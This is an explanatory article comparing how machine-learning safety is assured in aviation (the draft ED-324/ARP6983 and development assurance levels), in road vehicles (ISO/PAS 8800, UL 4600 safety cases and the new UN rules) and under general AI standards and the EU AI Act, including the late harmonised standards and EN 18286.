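# Machine-learning safety standards in aviation compared with those for cars, general AI standards and the EU AI Act

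## Aviation: what SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 are writing

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a function from examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Aircraft makers would like to use it for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image, but aviation has no finished standard for showing that a trained model is safe enough to fly. A joint committee of two standards bodies has been writing one since 2019. Its American half is G-34, a committee of the engineering society SAE International. Its European half is Working Group 114 (WG-114) of EUROCAE, a membership organisation near Paris that has produced aviation standards since 1963. The draft is one text with two numbers, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. (Older articles use AS6983, SAE's earlier number for it.)

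Other industries have the same problem. Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence (AI) in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on self-driving vehicles. SC 42, a committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, writes AI standards for all industries, and European bodies are drafting the standards that the EU's AI Act relies on. Aviation is a useful benchmark for all of these because its authorities have long approved designs before anyone flies them, and they expect a particular kind of evidence.

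### How an authority approves an aircraft system

Aviation law sets safety requirements in general terms. For example, rule 25.1309, which is similar in American and European law, requires the maker of a large aeroplane to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. The rule doesn't explain how to write software. Industry standards do, and if the authority is satisfied with a standard, it accepts it as a means of compliance, which is an agreed way for a company to show that it meets the law. EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2026) describes industry and the standards body as effectively writing the means of compliance themselves, and adds that in fast-moving fields they can revise a standard sooner than a legislator can revise a regulation.

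G-34 and WG-114 want their standard to have the same standing as DO-178C, the software standard that EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. An international committee wrote DO-178C, and both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it, so a supplier can do the work once and use it with both. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the ambition is a standard that authorities recognise as a means of compliance. Publishing the document would not be enough, because each authority would still have to accept it.

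How much work a company has to do depends on the development assurance level, or DAL. Engineers first carry out a functional hazard assessment to determine what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or worked wrongly. The worst credible outcome sets the level. The scale for a large passenger aircraft is as follows.

| DAL | Failure condition | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
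| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board, or a large loss of safety margin |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew |
| D | Minor | A slight loss of margin or slightly more work |
| E | No safety effect | None |

The levels grade care in development because software does not wear out at a rate engineers can estimate, as a valve does. Software fails because of mistakes in the program, and nobody can test it for long enough to credibly estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Developers must therefore do more planning, review and testing where a mistake would do more harm. The required level also depends on the aircraft's category. A catastrophic failure leads to DAL A on a large passenger aircraft, but EUROCAE notes that the same failure may require only DAL C on many light aircraft.

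### Why trained models do not fit

Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements for what the software must do, refine them until a programmer can implement them, and record the links from each requirement to the code and back. An assessor can pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves, and a line that serves none should not be there.

A neural network, the most common kind of trained model, has no comparable part that can be picked out. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behavior depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits how directly a requirement can be linked to its implementation. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins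 Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved, but their complaint about the existing rules is specific and extends to testing.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement; at DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The measure works because ordinary code branches. A test with the landing gear up does not run the instructions for landing gear down, and the coverage figure shows that those instructions are untested. A neural network mostly does not branch. Every input passes through all the layers, and every unit takes part to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe. That figure is correct, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from it about how the network would treat the next image.

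The committee first compared the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with the way developers build trained models, to find out how far this problem went. It published the result in April 2021 as SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 61-page Statement of Concerns that EUROCAE numbers ER-022. The committee concluded that the existing methods could not give enough confidence by themselves. An industry research project, AFE 87 of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, had reached much the same conclusion in 2020.

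There were other concerns besides traceability. If the training data lack a situation that the aircraft will meet, the model may behave in unintended ways, and conventional testing is poor at revealing this because no requirement describes the behaviour to look for. Designers and pilots may also be unable to explain a particular output. Connecting the model to the rest of the aircraft is difficult too, because engineers describe its performance with statistics, while the conventional systems that use its output are designed to receive a definite answer.

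*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide deck by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, explains the gap in existing standards by contrasting two kinds of engineering. In the traditional kind, people design software for other people to read and audit. In the other, data drive the design, and a machine produces the low-level detail. The committee kept the old standards for the first kind and set out to write a new one for the second.

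### From requirements to a trained model

The committee chose to apply the new text's rules to the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single unit for assurance. The constituent includes the processing because a model's behaviour depends on it. For example, a network may fail if the software that prepares its input images crops or brightens them differently than in training.

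A constituent can contain several separate software and hardware items, such as a program that prepares the images and a processor that runs the network, or it can be one part of a larger software item that is otherwise conventional. In either case, its boundary marks where the ordinary safety process stops and the new one starts.

Suppose a company wants a network to find the runway in a camera image and outline it on a cockpit display. The company first assesses the hazards, as it would for any other function. Say the result is DAL C, because a wrong outline would give the crew extra work at a busy moment, but they would still have other instruments to rely on. The team then follows the draft's machine learning development lifecycle, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as five processes.

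The first is requirements and architecture. The team writes down how the constituent's parts fit together and what it must do, including how close the outline must be to the real runway edge, how often it may be wrong, and in which conditions it has to work. Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which here might include dusk and light rain but exclude snow.

Data management comes next. The team sets quality criteria for its images, decides how to collect and prepare them, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. The data define much of the intended behaviour that requirements would define in conventional software, so leaving out a type of runway does the same damage as leaving out a requirement. An assessor therefore has to examine the data as critically as they would examine requirements.

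In model design, one of the draft's five processes, the team builds, trains and optimises the network, which is what most people picture as machine learning.

Validation and verification complete the list. To a machine learning engineer, validation usually means checking a model against a held-back part of the data while tuning it. In the draft, as elsewhere in aviation, validation means checking that the requirements are correct and complete. Verification means checking that the products of the work meet those requirements, including the datasets and the descriptions of the data processing as well as the trained model. A team could have a network that scores perfectly on its test images and still fail validation because nobody had specified what should happen at an airport with two parallel runways.

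The committee and EASA both use the term learning assurance for planned actions that give confidence that errors in training a model from data have been found and corrected. EASA's fuller definition also requires the constituent to generalise, which means performing well on inputs absent from its training, and to withstand disturbances such as noise in the picture. The level, which is set by the effect of a failure on the system, determines which objectives the team must meet and which records it must produce.

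### From the trained model to the aircraft computer

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the left arm running down from requirements through design to code and the right arm running up through testing to the complete system. The committee's "W-shaped" process puts two Vs side by side. The first covers requirements, data and training, and ends with a verified model. In the second, engineers implement that model in software or hardware, integrate it and test it in the system.

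The second V mostly uses standards that companies already know, DO-178C/ED-12C for software and DO-254/ED-80 for electronic hardware, and the committee has left both unchanged. The industry has added a layer like this before. When several aircraft functions began to share one computer, it wrote DO-297/ED-124 to sit between the system standards and those for individual items.

Between the two Vs, engineers check that the model implemented for the aircraft behaves the same way as the trained model. This check has no close equivalent in ordinary software. A team trains its network on powerful computers with tools that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, while the aircraft's computer is smaller and slower. To make the network fit, engineers may rewrite it in another programming language or store its weights with fewer digits. Each change can shift the outputs slightly, and a shift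 that makes no difference to a thousand images could move the outline on the next one. All the evidence from the first V concerns the trained model, so it applies to the aircraft only if the two models behave the same way.

Meeting the software standard, DO-178C, does not establish that the integrated software matches the trained model. Under DO-178C, a team shows that a piece of code meets the requirements for that piece. If image preparation runs in one item and the network in another, each can pass its own tests while the combination departs from the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore place the comparison with the trained model after integration, at the level of the whole system or the whole software.

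Once the model is installed, the committee treats it as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A model can make some errors and still count as correct, because its developers have already set the acceptable error rate in the requirements. For example, a runway detector that misses one image in 10,000 passes if the limit is two in 10,000, but fails if it is one in 100,000. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Much therefore depends on choosing the right threshold and on having test images that resemble real flights. The FAA has objected that the draft emphasizes the development process more than the deployed model.

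### The limits of the first issue

The committee has limited the first issue to supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as images on which someone has marked the runway. Training must take place offline, before the model enters service, and the model may not keep learning in flight, so an authority approves a model that will not change. The text applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground systems for air traffic management. EASA has made covering both aircraft and ground systems a condition of recognising it.

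The standard's most important limit is that a company cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a level above DAL C. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, the equivalent limits are assurance level 3 (AL 3) and software assurance level 2 (SWAL 2). The members could not agree on guidance for DAL A or B, and EASA has taken the same position in its own guidance. The FAA has already agreed a means of compliance for a system below DAL C, a DAL D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes.

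This ceiling probably contributes as much to safety as any of the technical processes. Nobody can yet show that a large network is free of unintended behaviour to the standard that DAL A implies, so the committee has limited the harm such behaviour could cause, which on an airliner is a major failure at worst. The protection varies, however, because the required level depends on the type of aircraft. Where a light aeroplane needs only DAL C for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the ceiling would, on paper, allow a trained model to perform it.

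Human factors and information security are also outside the first issue. Both omissions matter for the runway finder, because a crew may come to trust the outline too much, and an attacker might alter the training images or put a misleading pattern on the ground. The committee has set up a subgroup for each subject, and both are preparing reports that will assess the concerns but will not add objectives to the standard.

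### Timetable and status

Publication has slipped several times. In December 2023 the committee met in São José dos Campos, Brazil, to work on draft 5B, with about 40 members in the room and more than 100 online (SAE Update, 2024). An early plan was to publish the first version in the second quarter of 2025, but SAE's first ballot ended only on 7 April that year and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to answer.

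EUROCAE opened the draft, titled "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", for public comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025. By then the committee's target was June 2026, with a second SAE ballot planned for March. EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026), the April issue of its members' magazine, gave a later target of the third quarter of 2026. It also reported intensive work on the "non-concurrence" comments, in which a reviewer does not agree to the text as it stands.

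ED-324 was not published in the third quarter. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That date probably just means "fourth quarter", since the same page gives 31 December 2024 for a document that came out on the 12th of that month. Neither organisation appears to have announced the result of the second ballot, and there was no sign of the finished standard by early December. The delay is awkward for EASA, whose proposed AI rules refer to the draft. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September those rules were still awaiting responses to comments.

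The committee has finished two documents so far. The second, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is a taxonomy of AI techniques and sets no compliance objectives.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AIR6988 / ER-022 | Statement of Concerns | Published April 2021 |
| AIR6987 / ER-027 | Taxonomy of AI techniques | Published December 2024 |
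| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development and assurance of systems with machine learning | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| ER-043 | Human factors | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| No number yet | Information security | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| No number yet | Supporting information for ED-324 | Draft, target 30 June 2027 |
| AIR6994 / no ER number yet | Use cases | Draft, target 30 June 2027 |
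| No number yet | Reinforcement learning | Draft, target 30 June 2027 |

The use cases, which are meant to show how a company would apply the standard to different products, were due in the second quarter of 2026 but have been delayed by a year. On the current dates, the first companies to use ED-324/ARP6983 would not have them for about six months.

The committee told the FAA in August 2025 that a second issue of ED-324/ARP6983 is due to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. EASA extended its own guidance to the technique in June 2026. The committee has scheduled a gap analysis for June 2027, which will identify where ED-324/ARP6983 falls short for such models. The Statement of Concerns was the equivalent analysis for supervised learning, and the resulting standard is still a draft more than five years later.

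## Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document on the safety of machine learning in road vehicles, in December 2024, when aviation's ED-324/ARP6983 was still a draft. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds and builds on two older car standards that remain in force.

### The two older standards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together these ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Like aviation's DAL, the ASIL sets how rigorously a company must develop the part. But a DAL depends mainly on how bad the outcome would be, while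 an ASIL also depends on whether a driver can step in. If an emergency braking system misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, so the same miss deserves a higher level in a car with no driver.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and its software may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency. Engineers have to find the conditions that expose it, then improve the system or restrict its use.

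A trained model can cause either kind of hazard. A memory fault in the chip that runs it is a malfunction, while failing to recognise a person in a wheelchair is an insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI, but a project may need only one of them. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, but leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

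### A pedestrian detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) acknowledges in its introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly. Each company must instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI in its vehicle is safe enough. Most of the mandatory steps require the company to define something, justify it or trace it to something else, and the company chooses the numerical values.

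*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies these steps to a camera that detects stop signs. The steps apply equally to a camera that detects pedestrians and signals the emergency brakes when someone is in the way.

**Safety requirements.** The team derives the detector's requirements from those for the whole vehicle. Hawkins starts with a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works out what the detector must achieve on single video frames, allowing for the car's speed and its braking on a bad road. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. He also limits false detections, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. A pedestrian detector would need the same kinds of limit.

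Per-frame figures can mislead. At 30 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one roughly every three seconds, so the braking software has to wait until a detection appears in several frames. A 95% average could also come from a detector that finds 19 people in 20 in every frame and never finds the other one. The team therefore needs to state the conditions in which the figure must hold. Hawkins lists rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and partial obstruction. For pedestrians, the conditions would also include children, dark clothing and wheelchairs.

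ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for each component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. This gap is serious because the choice of target matters as much here as it does for aviation's runway finder.

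**Data.** The company must look for weaknesses in its datasets and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Hawkins wants the data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. His example uses about 52,000 images from German roads for a vehicle that will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that Britain does not use. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones. Accuracy might mean that annotators draw a box around the whole pedestrian even when a parked car hides their legs.

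The size of a dataset also needs to be justified. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) works through a requirement for 10,000 annotated images, in which reviewers check whether that number is statistically adequate for the operational design domain. The paper also uses simulators to create dangerous shadow scenes for testing. Simulation is useful for situations too rare or risky to film, but good results on simulated shadows are weaker evidence than good results on real ones.

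ISO/PAS 8800 also covers architectural measures, which make the system around the model safer. These include redundancy, monitoring, and ways to handle inputs that differ from the training data. In the pedestrian system, a radar could back up the camera, and a simple program could reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged lens. The company must also examine how the computers used for development differ from the one in the car, much as aviation engineers compare the trained model with the installed one.

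ISO 26262 lets engineers split a demanding requirement between independent parts, each with a lower ASIL. For a function rated ASIL D, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify model with a simpler monitor verified to ASIL B and a safe fallback state. The difficulty is keeping the two independent, since a monitor that relies on the same camera as the model may miss the same pedestrian.

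The scope and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 set no maximum integrity level, and ISO describes the guidance as relevant wherever AI may have to meet safety requirements. A carmaker can therefore use it for an ASIL D function, whereas the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 applies only up to DAL C. The carmaker still has to produce a convincing safety argument, and a large neural network is no easier to verify in a car than in an aircraft.

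**Verification and validation.** The team tests the sign detector alone and then as part of the complete AI system. Each component test needs a pass/fail criterion. Verification shows that the AI meets its own requirements, and validation confirms that the safety requirements hold once the AI is in the vehicle. Hawkins has people outside the development team assemble the verification images, with extra cases that combine fog, poor light and obstruction. His detector reaches the required accuracy score of 0.90 until artificial haze passes 0.5 on the test's scale. The team can then improve the model or tell the vehicle's designers to restrict driving in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 requires such limits to be reported, which matters because the people who train a model rarely decide where the car may drive.

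**Safety analysis.** Safety analysis traces the causes and consequences of the failures that tests reveal. One technique in the document's annexes, STPA, starts from unsafe commands. For emergency braking, these include braking too late, braking for no reason and releasing the brakes too soon. By working backwards from such commands, analysts can find faults outside the network. For example, Hawkins notes that the software tracking nearby objects has limited capacity and must merge or discard some of them, so in a crowd it could lose a pedestrian whom the network had correctly detected.

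**The assurance argument.** The team assembles the results into an argument that the detector is safe enough for its role. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes this work as spanning the whole life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, and Hawkins adds a piece of the argument after each step. A team that starts early can find gaps in its argument while it is still able to collect more data.

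After the car goes on sale, the company collects field data and periodically re-examines the safety argument. If electric scooters become common, for example, the original tests may no longer represent real traffic, because scooter riders look like pedestrians but move much faster. The company may then have to retrain the model, validate it again and approve the new version before sending it to cars.

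### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

PAS stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue quickly when an industry needs guidance. It requires less agreement than a full International Standard and can last six years at most, after which ISO must convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. Although it is called "publicly available", the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 costs 227 Swiss francs.

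On 10 February 2026, ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, its code for a standard that it will revise. The 2024 text remains available. ISO had considered a revised specification in two parts, but it abandoned the proposal for the second part on 16 March (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*). It has since registered the first two parts of a full International Standard instead, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). Part 2 of the new standard will set requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning, so the rules most relevant to a pedestrian detector may arrive last.

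Two technical reports will support the series. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI safety in road vehicles | Published, to be revised |
| ISO 8800-1 | Definitions and concepts | Project registered |
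| ISO 8800-2 | General requirements | Project registered |
| ISO TR 25016 | Use cases for ISO/PAS 8800 | Work began June 2026 |
| ISO TR 25026 | Methods and metrics | Work began June 2026 |

### UL 4600 and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to cars with or without a driver, while UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020. The current edition, the third, came out in March 2023 and added self-driving trucks.

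UL 4600 also covers much more than the AI, including infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). If the pedestrian detector went into a driverless taxi, the company would have to consider whether the network works and whether anyone cleans the camera.

The company sets all this out in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It has three layers:

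- A **claim** states what the company wants to establish, for example that the taxi's risk of hitting a pedestrian at a crossing is acceptably low.
- The **argument** explains why the claim should hold. Perhaps the camera finds people early enough for the taxi to stop, and a laser sensor takes over when glare blinds the camera.
- The **evidence** supports each step, with test results, braking measurements and an analysis of whether both sensors could fail together.

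This structure lets a reviewer ask whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, a million perfect images taken at noon would not support a claim about driving at midnight.

UL 4600 contains long lists of topics, called prompts, that a safety case must consider. They help engineers remember hazards they might overlook. UL Standards & Engagement gives examples such as mud on a sensor, dangerous weather and a pedestrian who enters the road unexpectedly, and says the safety case for a fleet will address thousands of such questions. A company can leave out topics that do not apply to its vehicle, but it must add any that the lists lack. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

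UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, minimum test mileage or compulsory design method. Phil Koopman, an engineer who contributed much of its content, told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). Most developers would still use ISO 26262 or a similar standard for individual parts and include the results in the safety case. Leaving these choices to developers suits a young technology, but it means two companies can both conform while accepting quite different levels of risk.

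Safety performance indicators are meant to show whether the claims in a safety case remain true on the road. Suppose the safety case depends on the taxi losing sight of a visible pedestrian at most once in 10,000 kilometres. The company counts such events across its fleet. If they happen more often, part of the safety case is wrong, and the company must correct the vehicle or the argument even if no one has been hurt.

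An independent assessor must also check the safety case, but the assessor can work for the same company. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The company need not publish the safety case, and the assessment report states how far the case meets the standard without revealing what the case contains.

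Gatik, which runs self-driving delivery trucks for companies such as Walmart and Kroger, says it bases its safety case framework on UL 4600. This statement describes the company's method but is not a published assessment that its trucks conform to the standard.

### Can a maker argue for anything?

The main criticism of safety cases is that a company can start with the conclusion it needs, that the vehicle is safe, and then collect evidence for it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias and that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, a public inquiry found that its safety case had missed the relevant hazards, partly because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

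UL 4600 has some protection against this. The prompts make a team address awkward subjects it did not choose, the assessor looks for gaps, and the performance indicators test the claims against events that the company does not control. The indicators are probably the strongest safeguard, although the company sets their thresholds and could make them too lenient if it is overly optimistic. The assessor is a weaker safeguard, since an in-house auditor can confirm that an argument is complete without establishing that it is right.

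### What the law requires

No law appears to require carmakers to follow ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require automated trucks that operate between states to have a safety case showing that they are at least as safe as trucks without the technology. UL Standards & Engagement promotes UL 4600 as a way of preparing such a case. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, last amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle law.

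The UN is about to make the safety case a legal requirement in many countries. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted identical rules for automated driving systems under two treaties, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not require members to accept each other's approvals.

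The new global rules for driverless vehicles require a documented safety case backed by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Makers must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules do not define this standard by a single performance figure. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would apply to the pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi but not to one in an ordinary car with emergency braking.

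The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 28 July, and they have six months from then to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

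## General AI standards and the EU AI Act

The standards for aircraft and cars are written for a particular kind of machine and the ways it can hurt people. A general, or "horizontal", standard has to suit every industry and apply to systems as different as a bank's credit model and a factory robot, so it cannot set a limit on how often a detector may miss. Many horizontal AI standards come from SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology. The EU considered relying on this work for its AI Act but decided it needed its own standards.

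### Certifying an organisation and assuring a product

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. The organisation sets objectives, assesses risks, considers how each system could affect people, audits itself and corrects any problems it finds. An outside body can inspect these arrangements and issue a certificate. No authority enforces the standard in its own right, and companies mostly seek a certificate to reassure customers.

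If the company that makes the runway finder holds such a certificate, an airline can infer that somebody there is responsible for the training images and that the company has a procedure for reviewing them. The auditor did not have to test whether the network finds runways at dusk, so the airline can't infer that it does. Good management makes a good product more likely, but two certified companies could sell runway finders with very different error rates.

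ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals more directly with the product. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. The general functional safety standard is IEC 61508, from which the car industry derived ISO 26262. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by the AI's role. At one end, a model makes safety decisions itself, like a pedestrian detector that commands the brakes. In between are models that engineers use only as development tools, and models that affect safety indirectly, for instance by causing a separate emergency stop to activate more often. At the other end, designers have isolated the model well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

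The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods fit it. Engineers can assess Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A small model might fall into Class I if engineers can check its every output, but a large image network would not. The classes help a team judge how hard its problem is, but TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements for a product to meet.

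Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to supply them. Part 1 is for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples. All three were still drafts in 2025. Their status at the end of 2026 is uncertain, but ISO's catalogue lists their current status.

| Document | What it addresses | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published December 2023 |
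| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety, guidance only | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | AI in functional safety, with requirements | Drafts in 2025 |

### How the AI Act relies on standards

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under other EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety check.

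Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep logs, inform users and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify that level numerically. Aviation rule 25.1309 similarly leaves out how to write aircraft software.

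Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

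Once a standard is cited, a provider that follows it gains the presumption of conformity. The provider no longer has to prove from scratch that it meets the law, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the Act. Providers may still demonstrate conformity in another way, but few are likely to want the extra work and legal risk.

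If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write common specifications instead. Systems that follow these get the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act, and can order corrections, withdraw a system from the market and impose fines. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own conformity, so an authority may not examine a system until people are already using it.

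Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The European Commission rejected the existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet this requirement because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment company could decide that unfair rejections pose little risk to its business, and run a consistent management system on that basis, while doing the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent.

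JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard's title means compliance. *BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, says that companies with ISO/IEC 42001 in place can use a mapping between their system and the Act's obligations, so they don't have to discard their earlier work. BSI also lists ISO/IEC 42001 with the "EN" prefix of a European standard, but only citation in the Official Journal can create a presumption of conformity.

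### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

In May 2023, the Commission requested the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That autumn, the two bodies' technical board made two decisions to help JTC 21 finish, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication.

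The delay mattered because most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers would have had to meet broad legal requirements without the documents that explained how. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules. It cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply.

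The obligations for high-risk systems with Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for high-risk systems in Annex I products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The new dates are fixed, so the obligations will apply even if the standards are late again.

A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Each postponement of that date therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

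EN 18286:2026 was the first standard to complete the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert lists both dates). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers how AI providers in any sector define, implement and maintain a quality management system.

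The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas. Quality management was one. In late October the European Parliament listed all the others as still in development:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

EN 18286 is thus also a standard for organisations. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, but no harmonised standard yet covers any of the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 8 to 15. A provider can therefore show that it runs its development properly but has no agreed way to show that its data are good enough.

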